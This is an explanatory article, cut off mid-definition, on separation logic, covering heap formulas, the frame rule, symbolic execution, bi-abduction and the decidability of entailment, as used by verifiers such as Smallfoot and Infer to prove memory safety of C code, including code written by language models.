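# Separation logic and the memory safety of code written by AI systems

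## What do memory safety, separation logic and entailment mean?

Separation logic is a formal system for proving that programs use computer memory correctly. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed it around 2000 as an extension of Hoare logic, a method from the 1960s for proving facts about programs. Hoare logic was poorly suited to programs with pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. The formulas of separation logic describe separate pieces of memory, so a proof about one piece still holds when other pieces are present. To find out whether a program misuses memory, automatic tools built on the logic check whether every memory that fits description A also fits description B. Logicians call this relation between A and B entailment.

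Memory safety matters most in C and C++, where the programmer manages memory by hand. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, attribute around two thirds of the critical vulnerabilities in major systems software, including Windows, Linux, Android and iOS, to memory-safety flaws. That share has held for over two decades, and the rate of such flaws has stayed roughly constant despite manual audits, static analysis and fuzzing (running a program on masses of generated inputs). One bad line among millions can give an attacker full control.

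That is the record for code that people wrote and reviewed. Language models now write low-level code too, and can produce it faster than people can review it. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue, 2026) calls the absence of correctness guarantees a major problem arising from the success of automatic programming. A proof checker gets around the shortage of reviewers, although someone still has to read the claim being proved. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only true claims, then an accepted claim is true whether a careful engineer, a careless one or a language model wrote the code and the proof.

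### Memory safety

A program is memory-safe if it never reads, writes or frees memory that it is not allowed to use at that moment. A C program, for example, requests a block of memory with `malloc`, receives its address, and gives the block back with `free`. It is allowed to read and write the block only between those two calls, but the language does little to enforce this.

In C, memory safety rules out several kinds of error. A null dereference follows a pointer that holds the reserved "no address" value. An out-of-bounds access reads or writes outside a block of memory, such as at the eleventh element of a ten-element array. Once the program has freed a block, any remaining pointer to it is dangling. Reading or writing through that pointer is a dangling dereference, or use after free, and freeing the block again is a double free. Specialists call out-of-bounds accesses spatial errors,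 and call use after free and double free temporal errors.

Some writers object to defining memory safety by a list of errors. matklad (2025), in *Memory Safety Is …*, argues that such lists describe executions of programs, whereas memory safety is "a property of an implementation". Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017), in *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, object that people disagree about which behaviours are errors, since many real C programs rely on pointer arithmetic that the standard leaves undefined. They add that the danger lies mostly in what happens after the error, when accidents of memory layout determine what the program does next. A Java program can also overrun an array, but the outcome is predictable. Their paper instead characterises a memory-safe language as one that guarantees that code can neither affect nor be affected by memory it cannot reach.

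These are good objections if the question is which languages are safe. But C is unsafe, and a verifier for it only has to establish that one particular program never commits an error. The list works well enough for that purpose, and the model below makes it exact.

A program leaks memory when it loses its last pointer to a block without freeing it. A leak involves no forbidden access, so a leaking program can still be memory-safe in the sense above, but many tools look for leaks anyway. SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, counts a C program as memory-safe only if all its dereferences and frees are valid and it keeps track of all the memory it has allocated (Beyer and Strejček 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). SV-COMP's 2024 *Call for Participation* separates this from "memory cleanup", the property that the program frees everything before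 it ends. A program that keeps a pointer to a table until it exits, without ever freeing the table, can therefore satisfy memory safety but not memory cleanup. The same rules let verifiers assume that `malloc` always succeeds, so a program that forgets to check for a failed allocation can pass as safe.

### The heap and its formulas

Separation logic describes a program's state as a store, which gives each variable its value, and a heap, which is a finite map from addresses to records. A record is the tuple of values in a block's fields. The program may not access an address outside the map. *Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) also uses a finer version in which each address holds a single value and programs can do the address arithmetic that arrays require.

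Take a heap with three one-field records:

```
address 10 holds 42
address 42 holds 16
address 16 holds 0
```

Let the variables x, y and z have the values 10, 42 and 16, and let nil be 0, which is never an address in the heap. This is a linked list with three cells.

The formula emp is true of the heap with no cells, and so false of this one. The formula x ↦ y, pronounced "x points to y", is true of a heap that consists of exactly one cell, at address x, with contents y. It is therefore true of the heap whose only cell is 10, holding 42, and false of the full example, which has two cells too many. The separating conjunction P * Q is true of a heap that splits into two parts with no address in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. Cutting the example into its single cells shows that it satisfies

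x ↦ y * y ↦ z * z ↦ nil.

Only the heap splits. Every part sees the same values for the variables.

The formula x ↦ y * x ↦ y is false of every heap, because * splits the heap into two separate parts and address x cannot be in both. For the same reason, x ↦ − * y ↦ − (the dash stands for any contents) guarantees that x and y are different addresses. This makes formulas much shorter. Reynolds gives the example of a short program that reverses a list in place, using two lists as it runs. With the ordinary "and", the formula describing its loop must add that nothing but nil is reachable from both lists, and each further list that the program should leave alone requires more such conditions. With *, these conditions are unnecessary because the formula already requires the lists to be in separate parts of the heap.

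A formula must also describe every cell in its part of memory. So x ↦ y * y ↦ z does not imply x ↦ y, which leaves out the cell at y, even though "P and Q" implies P in ordinary logic. An early version of separation logic allowed formulas to leave out cells, which suits languages with garbage collection. The stricter version can handle explicit freeing and, unlike the early one, can expose leaks.

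### Triples and the frame rule

A claim about a program takes the form of a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C is the command and Q is the postcondition. In Reynolds's definition, the triple holds if every execution of C from a store and heap satisfying P runs without faulting and, if it terminates, ends in a state satisfying Q. A fault is an attempt to read, write or free an address outside the heap.

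Memory safety is part of what a triple means, so it doesn't have to be stated separately. Even {P} C {true}, whose postcondition is always true, guarantees that the command C makes no invalid memory access when started in a state satisfying P. If [x] denotes the memory cell at address x, then {x ↦ −} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4} holds, but {emp} [x] := 4 {true} fails because the write faults on an empty heap. The guarantee covers only runs that start in a state satisfying P, and it does not ensure that C finishes.

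A valid triple rules out running off the end of a block, even if addresses are plain integers. In some executions the next address may belong to another block, so the access doesn't fault. But a valid triple must hold for all possible executions, and the allocator may place blocks anywhere. In some execution the address just past the block is unused, so the program faults there and the triple fails. However, Reynolds notes as a curiosity that the logic accepts a program that tests whether two one-field records are adjacent and, if so, treats them as a single two-field record.

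The rules for basic commands mention one cell each. For deallocation the rule is {x ↦ −} dispose x {emp}, where dispose plays the part of C's `free`. The frame rule carries such small facts over to larger heaps:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}, provided that C changes no variable occurring in R.

R describes the frame, the part of memory that C leaves alone. To see why the rule holds, suppose a heap splits into h₀, satisfying P, and h₁, satisfying R. If C faulted on the whole heap, it would also fault on h₀, which has fewer usable addresses, contradicting {P} C {Q}. So C runs without a fault, does to h₀ what it would have done to h₀ alone, and leaves h₁ as it was. The result therefore satisfies Q * R.

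The rule would fail with an ordinary "and" (∧) in place of *. The formula x ↦ − ∧ y ↦ 3 describes a single cell that x and y both point to, so writing 4 through x makes y ↦ 3 false.

The rule applies, for example, when the program removes the middle cell of the three-cell list. In C, the removal would be `x->next = z; free(y);`.

```
{ x ↦ y * y ↦ z * z ↦ nil }
[x] := z
{ x ↦ z * y ↦ z * z ↦ nil }
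dispose y
{ x ↦ z * z ↦ nil }
```

The frame is y ↦ z * z ↦ nil in the first step and x ↦ z * z ↦ nil in the second. If the program then reads [y], the proof fails, because the read needs a cell at address 42 and the last formula doesn't include one. This error is a use after free. A second `dispose y` fails for the same reason, and is a double free. If the programmer leaves out `dispose y`, address 42 is still in the final heap, so the postcondition x ↦ z * z ↦ nil is false of that heap, which reveals the memory leak.

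### Lists and trees of any size

Real programs handle lists whose length nobody knows in advance. An inductive predicate describes such a structure by referring to itself. The list segment ls(x, y), a chain of cells leading from x up to but not including y, holds in two cases:

- x = y and the heap is empty, or
- x ≠ y and, for some z, the heap satisfies x ↦ z * ls(z, y).

The example heap satisfies ls(x, nil). Removing the cells at 10, 42 and 16, in that order, leaves ls(nil, nil) on an empty heap, which is the first case.

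Papers define list segments differently, and the choice of definition changes which entailments are true. Reynolds leaves out the condition x ≠ y, so a segment from x back to x can be empty or a full cycle. *Tractable and Intractable Entailment Problems in Separation Logic with Inductively Defined Predicates* (Echenim and Peltier, 2025) uses segments with at least one cell. The definition above, which allows empty segments but not cycles, matches the lists in SEAL, a current analyser for C described in *SEAL* (Brablec, Dacík and Vojnar, 2026).

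A binary tree needs records with two fields. The predicate tree(t) holds if

- t = nil and the heap is empty, or
- for some l and r, the heap satisfies t ↦ (l, r) * tree(l) * tree(r).

Because of the *, the two subtrees cannot share a node. If address 10 holds (42, 42) and address 42 holds (0, 0), the structure is not a tree, since node 42 would have to belong to both subtrees.

The distinction matters in practice for `deletetree`, an example from O'Hearn's 2019 article, also called *Separation Logic*. Given a non-null node, the procedure calls itself on the left child, then on the right child, and then frees the node. Its specification is {tree(t)} deletetree(t) {emp}. For a nonempty tree, the precondition unfolds to t ↦ (l, r) * tree(l) * tree(r). The first call turns tree(l) into emp, with everything else as the frame. The second call does the same for tree(r), and the last command frees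 the cell at t. None of the tree's cells remain, so the procedure also leaks no memory. On the shared structure, the second call would read node 42 after the first had freed it, but the precondition excludes that heap. The tree predicate omits the data stored in the tree, which a proof of memory safety doesn't need.

### Symbolic heaps and entailment

Full separation logic allows formulas that are very hard to reason about automatically, so most tools work with a restricted kind, the symbolic heap. An example is

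∃z. y ≠ nil ∧ (x ↦ z * ls(z, nil) * tree(y)),

which describes a nonempty list at x and, in separate memory, a nonempty tree at y. A symbolic heap consists of equalities and disequalities between variables together with single cells and inductive predicates, with * between the cells and predicates, and possibly "there exists" in front. It has no negation and no "for all". To allow for alternatives, SEAL keeps a set of symbolic heaps for each point in the program, and the actual memory has to fit one of them.

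A formula A entails B, written A ⊨ B, when every store and heap that satisfies A also satisfies B. The entailment x ↦ y * y ↦ nil ⊨ ls(x, nil) is true because two linked cells ending in nil form a list. The entailment x ↦ y ⊨ ls(x, y) is false. If x and y are both 10 and the heap is one cell at address 10 that holds 10, the left side is true, but the right side is false because it requires an empty heap when x = y. Adding x ≠ y on the left makes the entailment true, and under Reynolds's definition of a segment it is true without that condition. The entailment ls(x, y) * ls(y, nil) ⊨ ls(x, nil) is true for lists of every length, so proving it requires induction, since checking cases one at a time would never finish.

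Entailments arise whenever one description of memory must replace another. For example, if the program is in a state that satisfies A and the next procedure requires B, the call is valid when A entails B, written A ⊨ B.

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer. Whether a given finite heap satisfies ls(x, nil) is decidable, because an algorithm can follow the pointers from x and check whether they reach nil after visiting every cell once. A class is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The standard example is whether a program halts, since one can run it and wait. Entailment between symbolic heaps is undecidable in general, as Echenim and Peltier recall, but suitable restrictions on the inductive predicates make it decidable.

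A checker is sound if everything it accepts is true, and complete if it accepts everything that is true. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every entailment is sound and one that accepts every entailment is complete. For an undecidable class of entailments, no checker that always halts can be both, so a tool meant to guarantee safety has to give up completeness. The 2024 scoring at SV-COMP reflects the same priority. A verifier loses 32 points for declaring a faulty program correct and 16 for a false alarm, and gains 2 for a correct proof.

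SEAL's entailment check is incomplete. When SEAL compares two sets of symbolic heaps at a loop, it checks whether each member of the first set entails some single member of the second. Suppose the first set contains only ls(x, nil), and the second contains one formula for the empty list and one for nonempty lists. Every list is either empty or nonempty, so the first set entails the second. But ls(x, nil) entails neither formula alone, so a check of this kind rejects the entailment. The analyser may then take longer or fail to reach an answer, but the check does not accept a false entailment.

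## How does a verifier reduce memory safety to entailment checks?

A verifier for separation logic uses symbolic execution, which runs the program on formulas instead of real memory. It starts from the precondition, a symbolic heap that stands for every store and heap satisfying it, and updates the formula to match what each instruction would do. Before an instruction accesses the heap, the verifier must show that the current formula entails that a cell exists at the address it uses. At the end, it must show that the final formula entails the postcondition. If every check succeeds, the program's Hoare triple holds, which guarantees memory safety.

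*Symbolic Execution with Separation Logic* (Berdine, Calcagno and O'Hearn, 2005) sets out the rules, and *Smallfoot* (2006), by the same authors, describes the tool they built on those rules. Smallfoot checks programs in a small language of its own and has built-in predicates for lists and trees. The programmer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each procedure and an invariant for each loop, and the tool does the rest automatically. It verified each example in the paper in a few milliseconds on an ordinary laptop.

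### Executing one instruction

If the formula is A * x ↦ y and the program writes z through x, the new formula is A * x ↦ z. The verifier doesn't need to check whether A also describes that cell, because * rules this out. A read copies a value out of the formula, `malloc` adds a cell to it, and `free` deletes one. At an `if`, the verifier follows one branch with the condition added to the formula and the other with its negation added, and both have to succeed.

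Often the formula has no explicit cell at x, only a predicate that covers one, so the verifier unfolds the predicate. For example, it may replace ls(x, nil) with x ↦ y * ls(y, nil), where y is a new name for the contents of the first cell. It may do this only if the current formula entails x ≠ nil, because an empty list has no first cell.

A loop could keep this process going forever, so the verifier cuts the program at the loop invariant. It checks that the invariant holds when the program reaches the loop. It then executes the body once, starting from the invariant plus the loop condition, and checks that the result entails the invariant. Together, these two checks cover any number of iterations. The verifier then executes the code after the loop, starting from the invariant plus the negated condition.

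### A loop that frees a list

The following loop frees every cell of a linked list whose records have the single field `next`.

```
while (x != nil) {
    t = x;
    x = x->next;
    free(t);
}
```

The precondition is ls(x, nil), the postcondition is emp, and the invariant is again ls(x, nil): at the start of each pass, x points to whatever is left of the list. Executing the body gives these formulas:

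```
{ x ≠ nil ∧ ls(x, nil) }
t = x;
{ t = x ∧ x ≠ nil ∧ ls(x, nil) }
    unfold the list at x:
{ t = x ∧ x ≠ nil ∧ (x ↦ y * ls(y, nil)) }
x = x->next;
{ x = y ∧ t = a ∧ a ≠ nil ∧ (a ↦ y * ls(y, nil)) }
free(t);
{ x = y ∧ t = a ∧ a ≠ nil ∧ ls(y, nil) }
```

The read changes x, so the verifier names x's old value a and rewrites the earlier facts in terms of a. Those facts now give the cell's address as a instead of x, and t still points to that cell.

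The whole proof needs five entailments:

```
on entry:         ls(x, nil)  ⊨  ls(x, nil)

before the read:  t = x ∧ x ≠ nil ∧ ls(x, nil)  ⊨  x ≠ nil

before the free:  x = y ∧ t = a ∧ a ≠ nil ∧ (a ↦ y * ls(y, nil))  ⊨  t = a

end of the body:  x = y ∧ t = a ∧ a ≠ nil ∧ ls(y, nil)  ⊨  ls(x, nil)

after the loop:   x = nil ∧ ls(x, nil)  ⊨  emp
```

The entailment before the read permits the unfolding. The entailment before the free shows that the cell at a is the one t points to, so the verifier can delete it. At the end of the loop body, replacing y with x turns the left side of the entailment into the right side. After the loop, the entailment holds because a list from nil to nil is empty by definition. Berdine and colleagues' algorithm also tests at each step whether the current formula contradicts itself, which is equivalent to checking whether it entails something false. A contradictory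 formula describes no state, so the verifier can skip the code that follows. None of the formulas here is contradictory.

All five entailments are easy, and the loop is memory-safe for lists of every length. If the programmer forgets `free(t)`, the cell a ↦ y is still in the formula at the end of the body, so the entailment there fails, which reveals the leak.

### The same loop with two lines swapped

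Now let the program free the cell before reading its `next` field:

```
{ x ≠ nil ∧ ls(x, nil) }
t = x;
{ t = x ∧ x ≠ nil ∧ ls(x, nil) }
    unfold the list at x, which is also t:
{ t = x ∧ x ≠ nil ∧ (t ↦ y * ls(y, nil)) }
free(t);
{ t = x ∧ x ≠ nil ∧ ls(y, nil) }
x = x->next;        stuck
```

The verifier accepts the first two instructions, but the proof stops at the read. The read requires a cell at x, and the only heap predicate left is ls(y, nil). Unfolding it would help only if the formula entailed both y ≠ nil and x = y. It entails neither, because it also holds when x = 10, y = nil and the heap is empty. The program reaches this state just after it frees the cell of a one-cell list.

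The algorithm makes one more attempt before giving up, because a formula can guarantee a cell without revealing which predicate contains it. Berdine and colleagues give the example

y ≠ z ∧ (ls(x, y) * ls(x, z)).

If both segments were empty, x would equal both y and z, which are different. If both were nonempty, the cell at x would be in two separate parts of the heap. So exactly one is nonempty and x must be allocated, and the verifier can continue by treating the two cases separately. To detect that x must be allocated, it adds another cell x ↦ − to the formula and looks for a contradiction. In the faulty loop it finds none, because nothing else occupies address x, so the algorithm returns "false".

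Testing could easily miss the bug. Freed memory often keeps its old contents until the allocator reuses it, so the faulty loop may appear to work.

A stuck proof doesn't always mean that the program is wrong, however. Consider the triple

{x ↦ − * y ↦ −} dispose x {x ≠ y ∧ y ↦ −}.

It is true, since the precondition puts x and y at different addresses. But the rule for `dispose` deletes the cell at x, leaving y ↦ −, which does not imply that x and y differ, so the final entailment fails. Berdine and colleagues found no naturally occurring program with this problem, apparently because programs tend to test the inequalities they depend on. But in one of their later examples, a queue that two processes access from opposite ends, they had to add a test that is true in every execution before Smallfoot would accept the code.

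### Procedure calls

When the program calls a procedure, the verifier uses the procedure's specification instead of executing its body again. Let A be the formula at the call and {B} f {C} the specification. A usually describes more memory than B, so the verifier looks for a formula F, the frame, such that

A ⊨ B * F.

By the frame rule, the state after the call satisfies C * F. Finding F is known as frame inference.

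A procedure `freelist` that contains the loop above has the specification {ls(x, nil)} freelist(x) {emp}. If a program holds two lists, ls(a, nil) * ls(b, nil), and calls `freelist(a)`, the frame is ls(b, nil), which is also the formula after the call. If the program then calls `freelist(a)` again, the verifier must find a frame F such that ls(b, nil) ⊨ ls(a, nil) * F. This would be possible if a were nil, but the formula doesn't guarantee that, so the verifier reports an error. If the first list was nonempty, the second call is a double free.

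Berdine and colleagues find the frame by trying to prove the simpler entailment A ⊨ B and seeing what remains. The prover removes matching parts from both sides. If the right side shrinks to emp while some cells or predicates remain on the left, these are the frame. Sometimes the prover must derive a fact before it can remove anything. Suppose the program's state is x ↦ − * y ↦ − and the procedure requires x ≠ y ∧ x ↦ −. The prover derives x ≠ y from the *, which lets it remove the inequality from the right side. It then removes the cell at x from both sides, leaving y ↦ − as the frame. If the procedure required x = y instead, the prover could not remove the equality, so it would find no frame and the tool would report an error.

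Specifications can also forbid accesses that the hardware and the operating system would allow. *Smallfoot* includes a small memory manager that keeps returned cells in a list for later reuse. Its `dealloc(y)` has precondition y ↦ − and postcondition emp, so the caller gives up the right to use the cell, although the cell still exists in the manager's list. A program that writes to the cell afterwards fails verification even if the write would leave the list intact. Many C programs have their own allocators, and for them it is more useful to define an invalid access as one the specification forbids.

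### Guessing the missing precondition

Writing preconditions for existing code takes a lot of work. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues (2011), in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, recall studying a program for days or weeks before they could start their earlier analyser. Their remedy was to let the tool guess. Abduction is the inference of a hypothesis that would explain or justify something, and in this setting the hypothesis is a piece of memory that the program needs. Bi-abduction looks for the missing memory M and the frame F together:

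A * M ⊨ B * F.

Suppose a function takes a pointer y as its argument and allocates two cells, x and z, each containing nil. It then calls `foo(x, y)`, which requires ls(x, nil) * ls(y, nil) and leaves ls(x, nil). The analyser started the function with emp, so at the call it has x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil and no information about y. It solves

x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil * M ⊨ ls(x, nil) * ls(y, nil) * F

with M = ls(y, nil) and F = z ↦ nil. It adds ls(y, nil) to the function's precondition and continues from ls(x, nil) * z ↦ nil, as if the list at y had been there from the start.

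Some solutions are useless. If M is set to everything that `foo` requires, the entailment holds only because the left side then contains the cell at x twice, which is a contradiction. The analyser therefore favours an M that is consistent with the rest of the left side and adds few requirements. Many candidates may remain, and Calcagno and colleagues use heuristics to choose among them.

Bi-abduction lets a tool analyse each function without seeing its callers, so the tool can analyse incomplete programs. If the analysis fails on one function, the tool can still find good specifications for others. Calcagno and colleagues ran their prototype, Abductor, on code that included the mail server sendmail and a Linux distribution. One code base had over three million lines. The results were partial, and the tool could prove nothing about some procedures, but the code didn't need weeks of preparation.

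### Finding loop invariants

Smallfoot asks the programmer for loop invariants. Other tools compute them by executing the loop symbolically and simplifying the formulas until they stop changing. Take a loop that builds a list by repeatedly putting a new cell at the front, starting from x = nil. The formulas before the first, second and third passes are

```
x = nil ∧ emp
x ↦ nil
∃a. x ↦ a * a ↦ nil
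```

and without further measures they would keep growing. Abstraction replaces the last formula by ls(x, nil), dropping the name a and the exact length. Another pass gives ∃a. x ↦ a * ls(a, nil), which abstraction again turns into ls(x, nil). Nothing new has appeared, so the analyser stops. Each formula it has seen entails ls(x, nil), and this is the invariant.

The general rule in Calcagno and colleagues' paper merges two consecutive pieces of a list into one segment when nothing else refers to the address where they meet. Their segments may be cyclic. Smallfoot's are acyclic, so merging x ↦ a * a ↦ z into ls(x, z) there would be wrong when z = x.

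Each abstraction step must replace a formula with one that the original entails. The new formula describes every state the original does, and possibly more, so a proof of safety for the new formula also covers the original. If abstraction can produce only finitely many formulas, the search for an invariant must end.

The extra states can make safe code fail. Suppose a loop builds two lists, at x and y, adding one cell to each on every pass. A second loop then walks down both and tests only x:

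```
while (x != nil) {
    x = x->next;
    y = y->next;
}
```

This is safe because the lists have equal length. But after abstraction the formula is ls(x, nil) * ls(y, nil), which allows a long list at x and an empty one at y. On the first pass the analyser cannot show y ≠ nil, so it cannot prove that the read of `y->next` is safe and raises a false alarm. A more precise predicate could record the lengths, but then the analyser would have to reason about numbers as well as shapes.

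A programmer who writes invariants by hand can face the same limit. *Smallfoot* mentions a stack algorithm by Maged Michael that several processes can use without locks. Matthew Parkinson and Richard Bornat had proved it correct by hand in separation logic, but Smallfoot's formulas could not express the invariant in that proof.

Soundness doesn't depend on who or what proposes an invariant, because the verifier rejects any proposal that fails the entailment check on entry or at the end of the loop body. For example, x ≠ nil ∧ ls(x, nil) fails the entry check for the list-freeing loop because the list may be empty.

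To infer a precondition for the list-freeing loop, Abductor starts from emp and finds that the first pass needs one cell, the second pass needs another, and so on. It abstracts these cells into a segment and, when the loop ends at nil, proposes the precondition ls(x, nil). This step is riskier than generalising an invariant, which makes the proof harder, because a more general precondition covers inputs that the analysis has not tried and on which the program may be unsafe. Calcagno and colleagues argue that the guess is reasonable, since few programs work on lists of length two or three but fail on length four or five. Abductor then executes the program again from the guessed precondition and discards the guess if the proof fails.

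### What a clean result means

If Smallfoot accepts a program, and Smallfoot itself has no bugs, then every procedure in the program satisfies its specification and is therefore memory-safe whenever its precondition holds. VeriFast, a verifier from KU Leuven, gives the same kind of guarantee for C and Java but needs more annotations from the user. Both tools are meant to certify programs, so they are designed to be sound even though this leads to false alarms.

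The guarantee covers only executions that start in a state satisfying the precondition. Berdine and colleagues' algorithm immediately accepts any code whose precondition is contradictory, such as x ↦ − * x ↦ −. This is logically correct but useless in practice, because no program state can satisfy that precondition. If a language model writes both the code and its specification, someone needs to check that callers can meet the precondition.

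Infer, an open-source analyser from Meta, makes the opposite trade-off. It grew out of the same research. *An Efficient Cyclic Entailment Procedure in a Fragment of Separation Logic* (Le and Le, 2022) describes Smallfoot's entailment procedure as central to the bi-abduction that Infer used. *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* reports that Meta has run Infer on large code bases for several years. Infer 1.3.0 removed the bi-abduction analysis and directs users to a newer engine, Pulse.

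Infer's *Pulse* is designed to find likely bugs while limiting false alarms. According to its documentation, it reports an error only when all conditions on the path to the error hold regardless of the input. If a function fails only for some arguments, Pulse records a "latent" issue and reports it only when it finds a call that triggers the failure. Smallfoot would reject such a function unless its precondition excluded those arguments.

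Pulse also makes optimistic assumptions about functions whose code it doesn't have. In one example from the documentation, a program allocates memory, passes the pointer to an unknown library function and never frees it. The library function only stores a number there, so the memory leaks. Without the function's code, Pulse can't rule out that the function freed the memory, so it reports no leak. The same lack of information can cause a false alarm, when Pulse reports a null dereference in a branch that never runs. A clean result from Infer therefore means that the tool found no error with enough confidence to report it. This is useful when reviewing a large amount of code, but it doesn't prove that the code is safe.

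With Smallfoot, the user has to trust the whole verifier, including the parts that split up the program, execute it symbolically and prove the entailments. With a proof assistant, the user has to trust only a small program that checks each step of a proof. Tuerk's *A Formalisation of Smallfoot in HOL* presents Holfoot, a tool built inside the proof assistant HOL. Holfoot reads Smallfoot specifications and generates proofs for HOL to check, so a bug in its proof search can make it fail but cannot make HOL accept a false theorem. Holfoot can also verify what a program computes, leaving the lemmas it cannot prove to a person or an SMT solver (an automatic prover for formulas about numbers and similar data). Another approach is to write the verifier itself in a proof assistant and prove once that it accepts only valid triples.

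A theorem proved in a proof assistant can establish exactly the property of a program that Smallfoot checks, with much less software to trust. The theorem is still about a mathematical model of the programming language, so it applies to the running program only if the compiler and the machine behave as the model describes.

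## Which heap entailments can an algorithm decide?

An algorithm can decide every entailment between formulas that contain only equalities, disequalities, single cells and built-in list segments. Berdine, Calcagno and O'Hearn proved this in 2004, and Smallfoot's reasoning about lists builds on their result. But programs also use trees, doubly linked lists and mixtures of the two. When programmers define their own predicates, whether an algorithm can decide entailment depends on how they write the definitions.

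### Joining two lists

A program that walks along a list often has to join the part behind it to the part ahead. The entailment that would allow this is

ls(x, y) * ls(y, z) ⊨ ls(x, z).

The entailment ls(x, y) * ls(y, z) ⊢ ls(x, z) is false for the acyclic segments used so far. Let x = 1, y = 2 and z = 1, and let the heap be 1 ↦ 2, 2 ↦ 1. The left side holds because the cell at 1 is a segment from 1 to 2 and the cell at 2 is a segment from 2 to 1. The right side is ls(1, 1), which fails because it requires an empty heap.

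Adding the condition x ≠ z is not enough. Let x = 1, y = 3 and z = 2, with the heap 1 ↦ 2, 2 ↦ 3, 3 ↦ 2. The left side holds again, with two cells in the first segment and one in the second. But a segment from 1 to 2 ends after a single cell, leaving two cells that the right side doesn't describe.

In both heaps, z is the address of a cell inside the first segment. The entailment becomes true if something rules this out, such as a separate cell at z:

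ls(x, y) * ls(y, z) * z ↦ w ⊨ ls(x, z) * z ↦ w.

The * keeps the cell at z out of both segments. Setting z to nil works too, because nil is never an address in the heap.

Another way out is to change the definition. Let ls⁺(x, y) be a segment with at least one cell that may form a cycle. It holds in two cases:

- the heap satisfies x ↦ y, or
- for some u, the heap satisfies x ↦ u * ls⁺(u, y).

Echenim and Peltier use these segments, for which ls⁺(x, y) * ls⁺(y, z) ⊨ ls⁺(x, z) is always true. The two-cell ring is no longer a counterexample, since it satisfies ls⁺(1, 1). The entailment also holds for Reynolds's segments, which can be empty or cyclic, so the ban on cycles causes the failure, not the empty case. Anyone who copies a lemma about lists from a paper, or from a language model trained on many such papers, should check which definition the lemma assumes.

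### An efficient algorithm for lists

The 2004 proof relies on the fact that any false entailment between list formulas fails on some heap where each segment on the left side has at most two cells. A one-cell list from x to y also satisfies x ↦ y, whereas a two-cell list satisfies only ls(x, y), and longer lists add no new cases. Both counterexamples above are within this limit. So an algorithm can try every combination of short segments and every way the addresses might coincide. This search always ends, but twenty segments already have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of lengths. Smallfoot searches for a proof instead, which also takes exponential time in the worst case.

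Cook, Haase and colleagues, in *Tractable Reasoning in a Fragment of Separation Logic*, found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its steps grow no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. This was unexpected because list formulas can contain hidden alternatives. The earlier example y ≠ z ∧ (ls(x, y) * ls(x, z)), for instance, doesn't specify which of its two segments is empty. Splitting into two cases for every such alternative can produce exponentially many cases.

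Cook and colleagues avoid the splitting by drawing formulas as graphs. Variables that must be equal share a node, and cells, segments and disequalities become different kinds of edges. The algorithm then simplifies the graph. Suppose the formula above also contains ls(x, w). One of the segments to y and z already contains the cell at x, so ls(x, w) must be empty, and the algorithm merges w with x without determining which of the other two segments is empty. If two cell edges leave the same node, the formula is contradictory. Each simplification shrinks the graph, so the process ends quickly. Finally, the algorithm tries merging each remaining pair of nodes and, if this leads to a contradiction, records that the two are different.

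To check A ⊨ B, the algorithm maps each node in B's graph to the node in A's graph labelled with the same variables. These labels leave only one candidate map, which is easy to check, whereas finding a structure-preserving map between two graphs is NP-complete in general. Every equality and disequality in B must also hold in A. A cell in B must map to a cell in A, while a segment in B may map to a path of cells and segments. Two parts of B may not use the same edge of A, because * requires them to be separate.

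If A is x ↦ y * ls(y, z) and B is ls(x, z), B's only edge maps to the path from x through y to z, and the check succeeds. If B is instead ls(x, z) * ls(y, z), both of its edges require the segment from y to z, so the check fails. Cook and colleagues work with cyclic segments and with formulas that may describe only some of the heap's cells. For formulas that must describe the whole heap, they outline an extra condition that B's edges together use every edge of A.

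Small additions to the language make entailment hard again. If formulas may join descriptions of the heap with the ordinary "and", they can encode the NP-complete problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours differ. The formula y₁ ↦ y₂ * y₂ ↦ y₃ provides three positions, one per colour. For each node i of the graph, ls(y₁, xᵢ) * ls(xᵢ, y₃) forces xᵢ into one of those positions, and xᵢ ≠ xⱼ gives neighbours i and j different positions. Some heap satisfies all these formulas, joined by "and", exactly when the graph has a three-colouring. An efficient entailment checker could test this by checking whether the combined formula entails x ≠ x, which only a contradictory formula does. Allowing "there exists" also makes entailment intractable, unless P = NP.

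### Three conditions on user-defined predicates

Iosif, Rogalewicz and Simacek (2013), in *The Tree Width of Separation Logic with Recursive Definitions*, gave the first decidable class that goes well beyond lists and trees. One of their examples is a binary tree in which every node also points to its parent and the leaves form a linked list. A database index might use something similar to look up single entries through the tree and scan ranges along the leaves. The definition has two rules, one for each case, with ⇐ read as "holds if":

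```
tll(x, p, a, b) ⇐ x = a ∧ x ↦ (nil, nil, p, b)
tll(x, p, a, b) ⇐ ∃l, r, z. x ↦ (l, r, p, nil)
                            * tll(l, x, a, z) * tll(r, x, z, b)
```

The four fields are the left child, the right child, the parent and the next leaf. Here a is the leftmost leaf and b is whatever follows the rightmost leaf. In the second rule, z is the leftmost leaf of the right subtree, which comes right after the rightmost leaf of the left subtree.

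Entailment is decidable if every rule satisfies three conditions, all of which `tll` meets.

**Progress** requires each rule to add exactly one cell. Both rules for `tll` do so. The following definition breaks the condition, because its second rule adds a cell at each end:

```
twin(x, y) ⇐ x ↦ y
twin(x, y) ⇐ ∃z, t. x ↦ (z, nil) * t ↦ (nil, y) * twin(z, t)
```

A predicate can describe a chain with a middle cell and equally many cells on either side. To recognise such a chain, an algorithm has to count without limit. A predicate that adds two neighbouring cells at a time is easier to handle, because it can be replaced by two predicates defined in terms of each other. A list of even length is one cell followed by a list of odd length, and a list of odd length is either a single cell or one cell followed by a list of even length.

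Strictly speaking, the predicates ls and tree from earlier also violate the progress condition, because their empty cases add no cell. An easy fix is to define the predicates only for nonempty lists and trees and treat the empty ones separately.

**Connectivity** requires the new cell to point to the first cell of every substructure that the rule mentions. In `tll`, the cell at x contains l and r, the roots of the two subtrees. A definition that breaks this condition is

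```
scatter(x) ⇐ x ↦ nil
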